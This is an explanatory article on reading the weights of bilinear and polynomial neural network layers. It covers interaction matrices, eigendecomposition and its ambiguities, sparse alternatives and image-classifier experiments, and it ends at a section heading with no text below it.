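# Weight-based interpretability of bilinear layers and polynomial networks

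## Why the weights of an ordinary MLP layer are hard to read

Weight-based interpretability tries to explain what a neural network computes from its parameters, without running it on data. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the mechanisms inside trained networks. In most current networks, the main obstacle is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, whose weights are hard to interpret. A bilinear layer can replace the MLP layer. It multiplies two linear maps of its input, entry by entry, and applies no other nonlinear function. Everything it computes can therefore be written as a table of pairwise interactions between inputs and studied with linear algebra. Networks that stack bilinear layers compute polynomials of their inputs, and some of the research on polynomial networks is much older than the interest in interpretability.

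### The parts of a transformer

Networks work on vectors, which are lists of numbers. A linear map turns one vector into another by making each output number a weighted sum of the input numbers, with the fixed weights stored in a matrix. Linear maps are easy to read because a weight's effect on the output never depends on the rest of the input, and because two linear maps in a row are equivalent to a single linear map, whose matrix is the product of the two. A stack of a hundred linear layers can therefore be read as one matrix, but it is also no more capable than one matrix, which is why networks put something nonlinear between the layers.

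An MLP layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, applies a fixed function σ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix P, which gives P σ(Wx). Each entry of σ(Wx) is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is the neuron's activation. A classic choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

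The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alternates MLP layers with attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that suits reading weights. The model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, its embedding. The residual stream is the running sum of the embedding and all layer outputs so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, from which the model computes next-token probabilities. Since the unembedding is linear, each token has its own direction in the stream, and its logit is the dot product of that direction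 with the final vector.

For small transformers with only attention layers, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices together to get tables that a person can read. These tables list, for example, how much an earlier token A raises the chance that C follows B. They left out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because they found them "much harder to get traction on".

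### A layer with two neurons

A tiny layer is enough to show the trouble. Let it have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU neurons. The first neuron receives x₁ + x₂, the second receives x₁ − x₂, and the output is the first neuron's activation minus the second's:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

There are four ways for the neurons to be on or off.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Neurons on | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
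| positive | positive | both | 2x₂ |
| positive | not positive | first | x₁ + x₂ |
| not positive | positive | second | x₂ − x₁ |
| not positive | not positive | neither | 0 |

The effect of x₁ on the output depends on the input. Raising x₁ by one raises the output by one when we start from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, lowers it by one from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −3, and has no effect from x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. The weights are the same in all three cases, but the input determines which of them act. Someone who ignored the ReLU and multiplied the two matrices together, as one may do with linear maps, would get weights of 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂ and conclude that x₁ is irrelevant. That conclusion is correct for the first row of the table but wrong for the second and third.

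The same thing happens in real networks. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) multiplied out the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier, ignoring its nonlinearities. This often exposed a simpler structure, but it failed on neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture. These neurons respond whichever side the fine texture is on, so a fine-texture neuron two layers earlier excites them in one arrangement and inhibits them in the other. The two effects cancel in the multiplied-out weights, so a strong connection appears to be absent.

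A layer with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, each with its own matrix, and the MLP layers of language models have thousands of neurons. For any single input, one can find the matrix by running the layer, noting which neurons are on and multiplying out the weights that remain. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, explains why this does not help with reading the weights themselves. The activations can be written as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and m(x) is a "modifier vector" with a one for each neuron that is on and a zero for each that is off. For other choices of σ, the entries of m(x) are σ(z)/z, where z is the neuron's input, and can take a range of values. In both cases, the general way to find m(x) is to first compute the layer's activations, which are what we are trying to explain.

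Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) describe a second problem in *Weight-based Decomposition*. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, the neurons form a privileged basis, and an analyst cannot replace them with more meaningful combinations of neurons. The residual stream allows such a change, since its axes can be replaced by rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Being tied to the neurons makes the weights hard to read because the neurons do not each stand for one thing.

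### Explanations from activations and from weights

Single neurons mostly do not correspond to single concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) reviews the evidence that they are "polysemantic", meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, which researchers call features, and fit in more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap. This overlap is called superposition.

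To recover the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer's activations over a large body of text. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. People then label a direction by reading the texts on which it is active. This activation-based approach, which explains a network from its behavior on a sample of inputs, has dominated recent work and produces interpretable directions.

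A weakness of activation-based methods is that their results depend on the sample of inputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for SAE features that detect whether a question is answerable. Features that did well on the dataset used to select them often failed on others, even where the SAE contained a good feature for the new data. Simpler linear detectors failed too, so the problem is not unique to SAEs. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites evidence that SAEs pick up artefacts of their training text when that text is unlike the model's own training data. And if no input in the sample triggers a behaviour, the activations contain no evidence of it. For this reason, *Weight Oracles* (2026) argues that activation-based methods cannot reveal hidden behaviours unless the investigator already knows which inputs to try.

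The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 directions for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were common to different runs. This figure probably overstates the problem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the unstable features contribute little individually and fall within subspaces that recur from run to run. Much of the difference between runs is therefore in the choice of axes within a shared subspace, but an analyst who wants to name individual features still has to make that choice.

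*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dictionary describes which features are present, but not how the layer forms them or what they go on to affect. A better dictionary would still leave this out. That information is in the weights, which Voss and colleagues compare to the compiled instructions of a computer program. Because the weights are the same for every input, an explanation that fully accounts for them also covers untested inputs. Sharkey and colleagues similarly count predicting a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" as one mark of understanding it.

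Weight-based explanations might offer guarantees. If an explanation accounts for most of a layer's weights, one could measure the remaining weights and bound how much they can change the output. Pearce and colleagues say such bounds are plausible but do not prove any. Their method also still depends on data in deep models, where they take the output directions to explain from SAEs, which are trained on data. Superposition is another problem, because it means that a large weight may not be meaningful. According to a preliminary 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, when two layers hold overlapping features, the weights between those features contain "interference", connections that exist only because the directions overlap.

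Some weights in ordinary models can still be read. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes weight matrices inside the attention heads of CLIP, a model of images and text, and assigns concepts to the pieces without a dataset. For MLP layers, *Circuit Insights* (2025) reads features from the weights of a transcoder, a sparse substitute trained to imitate the layer. This matches or beats existing methods on features that do not depend on context. But the transcoder only approximates the layer, and it learns the approximation from data. Reading the MLP layer itself, exactly and for all inputs, requires a way to handle the nonlinearity σ.

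### Gated and bilinear layers

Many current language models already use a different MLP layer, the gated linear unit (GLU). It applies two matrices to the same input, passes one of the results through σ, and multiplies the two entry by entry before projecting to the output:

P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

The factor σ(Vx) is the gate, since it controls how much of each entry of Wx gets through. SwiGLU, the common form, takes the smooth Swish function for σ. Remove σ altogether and what remains is the bilinear layer:

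P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

The result is still nonlinear, because x enters twice. But the modifier vector is now just Vx, a linear function of the input, and Sharkey's circularity disappears. Take the two weighted sums from the ReLU example and multiply them instead:

y = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

The effect of x₁ still depends on how large x₁ is, but one formula holds for every input, so no table of cases is necessary. The formula's coefficients come directly from the weights. Each coefficient belongs to a pair of input variables, so the coefficients for one output form a square matrix. Stacking the matrices for all the outputs gives a three-way array, with one index for the output and two for the input variables.

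Such an array is a tensor of order three. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector as a tensor with one index and a matrix as a tensor with two, and the order can be arbitrarily high. The tensor of a bilinear layer describes the layer completely. An ordinary MLP layer has no such description, because the contribution of one feature can depend on all the others at once, in a way that does not split into a sum over pairs.

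Later papers credit the bilinear layer to Mnih and Hinton's *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling* (2007), though whether they invented it depends on how strictly one defines the layer. One of the paper's models predicts a vector for the next word as a linear function of the preceding words' vectors, then scores each word in the vocabulary by the dot product of its own vector with the prediction. This score is bilinear in the context and the candidate word, whereas the bilinear layer multiplies two maps of the same input.

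Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) used that form in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, the paper that named the GLU. They chose the gate because it leaves a linear path through the layer along which the training signal does not fade, not for interpretability. They treated ReLU as a simplified GLU whose gate opens or shuts according to the sign of the input. They used the bilinear layer as a control to measure how much the nonlinear gate contributed. On a benchmark of about a billion words, a purely linear network reached a perplexity of 115 (lower is better), the bilinear one reached 61, and the GLU was roughly 20 points lower still.

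Shazeer (2020) put these layers into transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. In pre-training, the bilinear version did better than the ReLU baseline and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Shazeer attributed the gains to "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation for them.

In a 2023 note, Sharkey proposed using bilinear layers, which can be analysed mathematically and were already known to be competitive, to bring MLPs into the framework of Elhage and colleagues. The note also suggested, more speculatively, that if a network has far too many features to list, one might instead learn the rules by which its layers construct them from simpler ones. It contained no experiments. Those came in June 2024, when Pearce, Dooms and Rigg decomposed the tensors of small image classifiers and, more tentatively, of small language models. In October, the three worked with José Oramas and Sharkey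 to extend the work to interactions between SAE features in larger language models. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends it to transformers whose attention is also bilinear. As of August 2026, Tarasov and colleagues knew of only a handful of works that analyse this kind of structure in language models, and of no earlier interpretability survey that covered them.

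## Interaction matrices and their eigenvectors

The interaction table of a bilinear layer takes only a few lines of algebra to derive. Start with one hidden unit, meaning one entry of (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). The unit has a row of weights w from W and a row v from V, and its value is the product of two weighted sums. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for every pair of inputs:

(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

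The entry in row i and column j of the matrix wvᵀ is wᵢvⱼ, the weight on the product of inputs i and j. In the earlier example, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), the unit has w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), so both rows of its matrix are (1, −1). The diagonal holds the coefficients of x₁² and x₂². The other two entries, −1 and +1, both multiply x₁x₂, so they cancel.

An analyst usually wants to explain an output direction u rather than a hidden unit. In an image classifier, u might be the direction whose dot product with the layer's output is the score for the digit 3. Each hidden unit k contributes to this score with a fixed weight αₖ, which is the k-th entry of Pᵀu. The output along u is therefore a weighted sum over the units:

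u·P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) = Σₖ αₖ(wₖ·x)(vₖ·x) = xᵀMx, where M = Σₖ αₖwₖvₖᵀ

M has one row and one column per input, however many hidden units the layer has.

Part of M is redundant. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(M + Mᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(M − Mᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx. Only zero equals its own negative, so the antisymmetric part contributes nothing on any input. What remains is the interaction matrix:

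Q = ½(M + Mᵀ)

In the example, Q has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), which gives x₁² − x₂². Swapping w and v in some of the hidden units would change M but not the output. Q would also stay the same, because the polynomial's coefficients determine it. Qᵢᵢ is the coefficient of xᵢ², and 2Qᵢⱼ is the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ for i ≠ j. Two bilinear layers have the same output along u for every input exactly when they have the same Q.

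Stacking the interaction matrices of all the output coordinates gives the bilinear tensor B. The interaction matrix Q for any output direction u is the sum of B's slices, weighted by the entries of u. Because Q is linear in u, interaction matrices can also be subtracted, as *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) points out. The matrix for "4" minus the matrix for "9" describes everything in the layer that favours one answer over the other.

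### Eigenvectors

With 512 inputs, Q has 131,328 distinct entries, too many to read one by one. An eigenvector of Q is a direction v that Q only stretches, so that Qv = λv, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. According to the spectral theorem, a symmetric matrix of real numbers with d rows has d eigenvectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, and their eigenvalues are real. If v₁, v₂, … now stand for these eigenvectors instead of the rows of V, then

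Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and so xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

The output is a weighted sum of the squared projections of the input onto the eigenvectors, with the eigenvalues as weights. This formula is exact for every input and has no cross terms, so researchers can study each eigenvector's contribution separately.

In *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) used the same algebra to study simulated neurons of the visual cortex. They explain that, among all inputs of length one, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue produces the highest output, which equals that eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue produces the highest output among inputs perpendicular to the first, and so on down to the last, which produces the lowest output.

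Keeping only the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the best rank-k approximation to Q. The error on an input x is at most the largest magnitude among the dropped eigenvalues times the squared length of x. This gives the bound on leftover weights that Pearce and colleagues hope for, for one direction of one layer, but the bound is useful only if the dropped eigenvalues are small. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, helps by lowering the rank.

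Each term depends on (v·x)², which stays the same when either v or x is negated. The sign of an eigenvector is therefore arbitrary, and only the eigenvalue determines whether the term raises or lowers the output. In an image model, one can draw an eigenvector as a picture with positive pixels in blue and negative pixels in red. An input that overlaps with only the blue region or only the red region activates the eigenvector strongly, but overlaps with both cancel. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The whole layer also gives x and −x the same output, and doubling the input quadruples the output.

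### The product of two features

A simple test is the product x₁x₂, which acts as a logical AND when each input is either 0 or 1. Its interaction matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues +½ and −½, and the decomposition is a familiar identity:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

| x₁ | x₂ | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
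| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and the two terms cancel. When both features are present, the positive term grows and the negative term vanishes. A pair of opposite eigenvalues therefore indicates a product of two features. Pearce and colleagues found such a pair, +0.62 and −0.66, in a language-model circuit that combines negation with sentiment. The product acts as an AND only when neither input is negative, since (−1, −1) also gives 1.

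The eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign only if the two features are perpendicular. For a hidden unit whose rows w and v have length one, the eigenvalues are ½(w·v + 1) and ½(w·v − 1), and the eigenvectors point along w + v and w − v. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) note in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that the symmetric matrix of one unit has rank at most two and splits into a signed sum of two squares. For example, the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) overlap, and their product (a·x)(b·x) has eigenvalues 0.8 and −0.2, with neither eigenvector pointing along a or b.

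We can recover the features in this case. If Q has one positive eigenvalue λ₁, one negative eigenvalue λ₂ and no other nonzero eigenvalues, it is the product of two linear functions with directions √λ₁v₁ + √|λ₂|v₂ and √λ₁v₁ − √|λ₂|v₂. With the numbers above, the formula gives exactly a and b. No other pair of factors gives the same product, apart from scaling one factor up and the other down by the same amount.

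Such a matrix can also be read as a difference of squares. The earlier example, x₁² − x₂², has eigenvalues +1 and −1 and factors as (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), and Q is the same whichever way the expression is written. Dooms and colleagues prefer the difference of squares and describe a positive and a negative square together as a detector for one direction and not the other. This is the natural description if x₁ and x₂ stand for recognisable things, while the product is more natural if their sum and difference do.

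### Biases

Without biases, a bilinear layer can only add up products of two inputs, so it cannot produce a term like 3x₁. Adding a constant vector to each of the two maps changes this:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) + [c ⊙ (Wx) + b ⊙ (Vx)] + b ⊙ c

The biases b and c add linear terms and a constant term to a bilinear layer's outputs, but the method of analysis stays the same. If a constant 1 is appended to the input, b can become an extra column of W and c an extra column of V, which gives an equivalent bilinear layer without biases. Its interaction matrix has one extra row and column, which hold half of each linear coefficient, and the corner where they meet holds the constant.

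The AND example explains what a linear effect looks like after this change. It is a product of an input with the constant 1:

x₁ = ¼(x₁ + 1)² − ¼(x₁ − 1)²

So it appears as another pair of opposite eigenvalues. Each square now has its minimum away from zero, which is how a layer with biases can give different outputs for x and −x.

Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance. The exception was a toy classification task in which the model had to learn a threshold. In principle, a layer with biases can compute every logical gate on two inputs, but they report that trained models often rely on quadratic patterns in the data instead of learned constants.

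When a function has a linear term, the eigenvectors of its quadratic part do not fully describe it. Doubling the input doubles the linear term and quadruples the quadratic one, so their relative size depends on the length of the input. Berkes and Wiskott show that the most effective input direction is the linear term's for very short inputs and the first eigenvector for very long ones. The quadratic term was larger on average in 46 of 50 simulated neurons, but they cite recordings from the gerbil's ear in which both terms contribute.

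### Three routes into a layer

Pearce and colleagues describe three ways to analyse B, depending on which features the analyst already has.

Suppose first that the features are known at both ends of the layer, for example from SAEs trained on its inputs and outputs. The input is then approximately a sum of feature directions fᵢ with activations zᵢ. Putting this sum into xᵀQx gives

Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ(fᵢᵀQfⱼ)

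The number fᵢᵀQfⱼ measures how strongly features i and j interact. It depends only on the weights and the dictionary, and computing it requires no eigenvectors. Sharkey had already derived this sum over pairs in the 2023 note. Since an SAE activates few features at a time, few pairs matter on any one input. When the goal is to explain an output feature, u is the direction that the output SAE uses to detect it, and a ReLU follows the sum.

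If only the output features are known, the eigendecomposition finds the input directions that matter for each of them. In a shallow classifier, the unembedding provides one output direction u per class. In a deeper model, the output directions can come from an SAE or from analyzing a later layer. The eigenvectors for one u are perpendicular to each other but can overlap with those for another u, so an input designed to activate an eigenvector for "3" may also activate some for "8".

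The third route uses a higher-order singular value decomposition, which Sharkey had already suggested, and needs no features. The method flattens each output coordinate's interaction matrix into a row and stacks the rows into one matrix. A singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into a sum of parts, ordered by size. Each part pairs an output direction with a row, which the method reshapes into an interaction matrix and decomposes into eigenvectors.

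Pearce and colleagues tried this on a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The second also contrasted horizontal with vertical lines, but mostly in the top half of the image, where it split the digits by the orientation of their top stroke. A single digit, such as 5 or 6, dominated some directions, and the less important directions were harder to describe.

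They conclude that the results were not much more interpretable than those of the digit-by-digit analysis, though they expect the method to become more useful, and to need more computation, with more output classes. Pearce and colleagues wrote in their first paper that one reason to prefer the second route, where it is available, is that the analyst can choose a u that already means something. The singular value decomposition instead chooses directions by how much of the weights they account for, and forces them to be perpendicular.

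### What an eigenvector stands for

The eigendecomposition describes the layer's function exactly, but a single eigenvector may not correspond to anything meaningful. Matrices built by hand are a good way to test whether it does, because we know what went into them.

Suppose a layer adds the squares of the two overlapping features from before, so that Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The rows of Q are (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The eigenvectors are roughly (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), which point along a + b and a − b. Neither eigenvector matches a or b, so someone who read them as features would misidentify both features.

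The first eigenvector nevertheless predicts the output well. On the input a, the true output is 1.36 and its term alone gives 1.28, and the same holds for b. A good approximation from a few eigenvectors is therefore evidence that the function is simple, but not that the eigenvectors are its natural parts.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier. To find out what a neuron responds to, they often subtract the covariance of all stimuli from the covariance of the stimuli that make it fire, then take the eigenvectors of the result. Kaardal, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying Functional Bases for Multidimensional Neural Computations*, point out that for a cell with two overlapping inputs, this typically yields the sum and difference of those inputs. They simulated a cell that fires when a pattern is strong enough in at least one of the four corners of an image. The eigenvectors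 spanned nearly the right subspace, but each one mixed the four copies of the pattern.

Kaardal and colleagues recovered the copies by fitting a logical OR to the cell's responses within that subspace. The fitted model's predictions correlated with the true firing probability at 0.97, compared with 0.77 for a logical AND. The fit required 200,000 stimuli and an assumption about the form of the computation, and an analyst who looks only at Q has neither.

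One can object that a and b were never the true features of Q either. They are special only because we built the matrix from them. A layer with two hidden units that compute suitably weighted squares along a + b and a − b would give the same output on every input. Berkes and Wiskott show that this freedom is general. Once each eigenvector has absorbed the square root of its eigenvalue's magnitude, one can rotate the positive squares among themselves, and the negative squares among themselves, without changing the output. The freedom is in fact wider than that, because positive and negative squares can mix:

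x₁² − x₂² = (1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂)² − (0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂)²

The eigenvectors are just the choice that is perpendicular. Any reason to prefer a and b would have to come from outside this matrix.

A second output can help identify a and b. Suppose the interaction matrix for another output direction is aaᵀ + 2bbᵀ. Its eigenvectors are not a and b either, but subtracting the first matrix, aaᵀ + bbᵀ, leaves bbᵀ, which determines b up to sign. Several outputs that use the same features in different proportions can identify those features jointly, even if no single output does.

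#### Equal eigenvalues

If a and b are perpendicular and have equal weight, Q scales every vector in their plane by the same factor. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane are then valid eigenvectors, so the pair an algorithm returns is arbitrary.

Berkes and Wiskott describe an example of this, a simulated neuron whose two largest eigenvalues were 6.56 and 6.54. Both eigenvectors were patches of stripes with the same orientation, shifted by a quarter of a cycle from each other. The neuron responded almost equally to any mixture of the two, and so to stripes of that orientation at any shift. This is a property of the plane the two eigenvectors span, so an analyst who looked at only one of them would miss it. When Berkes and Wiskott rotated the squares at random, the resulting patches had less structure than the eigenvectors, but the orientation and spacing of the stripes remained visible.

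Eigenvectors are also unstable when their eigenvalues are nearly equal. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has eigenvectors along the two axes, while the matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) has them along the two diagonals, although no entry differs by more than 0.01. Two training runs could therefore learn almost the same function but have quite different eigenvectors. In such cases it makes more sense to compare the subspaces spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are nearly equal.

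#### Rescaled inputs

Eigenvectors also depend on the units of the input, because changing the units can change lengths and right angles. Rotating the coordinates preserves the decomposition, but stretching them can change it, even though the function stays the same. For Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ, we can describe each input by the two numbers z₁ = a·x and z₂ = b·x. The output is then z₁² + z₂², so the eigenvalues are 1 and 1 instead of 1.6 and 0.4, and any two perpendicular directions in the new coordinates can be the eigenvectors. If we set z₂ = ½(b·x) instead, the output is z₁² + 4z₂², so the eigenvalues are 1 and 4, and the two squared terms are (a·x)² and (b·x)².

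Sylvester's law of inertia states that an invertible linear change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve only the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. It therefore preserves the mark of a product, which is one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The sizes of the eigenvalues can change, and so can a ranking of eigenvectors by importance.

For images this is a mild problem, since all pixels share a natural unit, but there may be no such unit inside a network. One can often stretch a coordinate between two layers and compensate in the neighbouring weights, a kind of symmetry that matters more in deep networks. A possible remedy is to measure each direction relative to how much it varies over real data. Berkes and Wiskott rescaled their inputs in this way before fitting their model, but the analysis then no longer rests on the weights alone. They also warn that the input with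 the highest output may hardly ever occur, in which case it is a poor guide to what usually drives the unit.

### Eigenvectors with several meanings

Pearce and colleagues, who proposed the method, expected some of these problems. In their first paper, they noted that one of the top eigenvectors for the digit 1 contained 1s at two different slopes, one in its positive part and the other in its negative part. They also imagined a version of MNIST in which each digit occupies only one quadrant of the image. A single eigenvector would then probably contain features for all four quadrants.

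The algebra explains why. For two patterns a and b,

((a − b)·x)² = (a·x)² + (b·x)² − 2(a·x)(b·x)

If no input contains both patterns, the last term is always zero, and one square gives the same result as two. The same is true of a + b. Nothing in training favors separating the patterns, so the eigenvector ends up with two meanings. This is especially likely in language models, because most words and topics are absent from any given text. Pearce and colleagues expected that the eigendecomposition alone would not be enough to find features with a single meaning. They also expected that requiring eigenvectors to be orthogonal would split one feature among several of them. In the later paper, they repeat that nothing guarantees a single meaning and add that orthogonality is likely to be a greater obstacle when Q has many large eigenvalues.

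*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives partial support for using eigenvectors. It studies how Q changes during an idealised form of training that starts from small weights and penalises the squared distance between Q and a target matrix. The paper assumes that the learned matrix lines up with the target's perpendicular components. Each component then grows towards its target value at its own rate, without affecting the others. If a task consists of perpendicular parts of different strengths, the eigenvectors should recover them. But if the target is aaᵀ + bbᵀ, its perpendicular components lie along a + b and a − b, so training would learn those separately, rather than a and b. The result therefore supports treating eigenvectors as units of learning, but as units of meaning only when the parts of the task are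 themselves perpendicular.

### Sparse decompositions without right angles

Pearce and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement that directions be orthogonal and applying sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to the bilinear tensor itself. Such a dictionary could contain both a and b, and more directions than the input has dimensions. Sparsity, instead of orthogonality, would then determine which of the many possible decompositions is selected.

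Dooms and colleagues have built something close to this, though for a model's activations instead of a layer's weights. Their bilinear autoencoder compresses the matrix xxᵀ, which holds all pairwise products of an activation vector's entries, and then reconstructs it. Each of its features is a quadratic function of x with its own interaction matrix. In an earlier version, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), each feature was a single product of two linear maps. The newer paper compares three designs:

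- In the atomic design, each feature is one square, (w·x)².
- In the composite design, each feature is a weighted sum of a few squares from a shared dictionary, whose directions need not be perpendicular. Only 0.1% of the possible weights can be nonzero.
- In the quadratic design, the weights are free.

On the small language model Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion parameters), the free design reconstructed the activations best, followed by the composite design and then the atomic one. In the layer that Dooms and colleagues examined most closely, five dimensions captured most composite features well. The free design's features had consistently high rank, so simple features appeared only when the training enforced them.

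Some composite features show why several dimensions can belong together. One is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on "for" in other contexts. To inspect such a feature, the paper plots activations in the space spanned by its leading eigenvectors and examines the overall shape. The boundary of the region where the feature is active is an ellipsoid if the eigenvalues all have the same sign, and a hyperboloid if the signs are mixed. This method doesn't require labeling each eigenvector separately, so tied eigenvalues aren't a problem.

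Dropping the requirement that features be orthogonal did not make them unique. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty. Individual features agreed by only 15–50%, while the subspaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues had found much the same in ordinary SAEs. Dooms and colleagues conclude that finding the true decomposition matters less than finding the most interpretable one among those that reconstruct about equally well. Their experiments decompose activations, so they don't show how stable a sparse decomposition of a trained layer's tensor would be. The example with two outputs suggests that there might be fewer possible decompositions of the tensor, because its outputs share features.

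## Mechanisms read from image, game-playing and arithmetic models

Small image classifiers are a convenient first test of the eigendecomposition because each output direction corresponds to a named class and the inputs are pixels, which people can inspect visually. Pearce and colleagues trained them on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each model has a linear embedding, a single bilinear layer and a linear head that gives one score per class. Each eigenvector can be mapped through the embedding weights to pixels and viewed as an image.

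### Digits and clothing

Each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction are far from zero. The top positive eigenvector usually looks like a typical example of the digit or a curve specific to that digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke in two different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive. One pattern in them is an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a flat stroke. For images of clothing, the top eigenvectors respond to edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. Positive and negative pixels cancel in an XOR-like way, which suits edge detection because a uniformly bright area has little effect.

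Looking at one eigenvector at a time can mislead. In the first paper by Pearce and colleagues, the three images that most strongly activated the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The leading negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so the two eigenvectors probably cancel out on 4s. In the later paper, a badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The model still classified it correctly, because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least.

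To find out how many eigenvectors matter, Pearce and colleagues deleted all but the largest few for each digit. In the first paper, keeping ten per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. In the later paper, keeping only a handful reduced it by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also consistent across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), and similarity was higher for larger models. It was lower between models of very different sizes. The top eigenvectors of a model of width 300 had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6 with their best matches in a model of width 30, though some of these still looked alike as pictures.

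In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, another group (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) put a mild nonlinearity back into the gate and decomposed the weights as if it were absent. On both datasets, the leading eigenvectors resembled their classes, and the most important ones had a similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear layer. Because the decomposition is not exact for a layer with this nonlinearity, the result is stronger evidence that the patterns are stable than that they explain the layer accurately.

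#### Noise and weight decay

Training affects how readable the eigenvectors are. Without regularisation, they had large values on pixels near the image border, which are almost never lit in the data. This sign of overfitting is visible in the weights alone. Adding random noise to the training images removed these values and concentrated the eigenvectors on fewer pixels. Dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training, did not eliminate the overfitting even at rates above one half.

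Noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, while weight decay reduced it without changing the eigenvectors themselves much. The main text of the later paper says that noise lowers the rank, but the measurements in its appendix indicate that noise raises it. Pearce and colleagues suggest there that noise makes the eigenvectors more specialised and therefore more numerous. Randomly shifting the training images also raised the rank, because the model then had separate eigenvectors for the same pattern in different places.

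Low rank and a clean picture are therefore separate goals, and a model may need both kinds of regularisation to achieve them. In the first paper, noise alone raised accuracy from 98.05% without regularisation to 98.34%, while noise combined with weight decay left it at 98.05%. Two classifiers can be equally accurate even when a person can understand the weights of only one.

#### Changing the image

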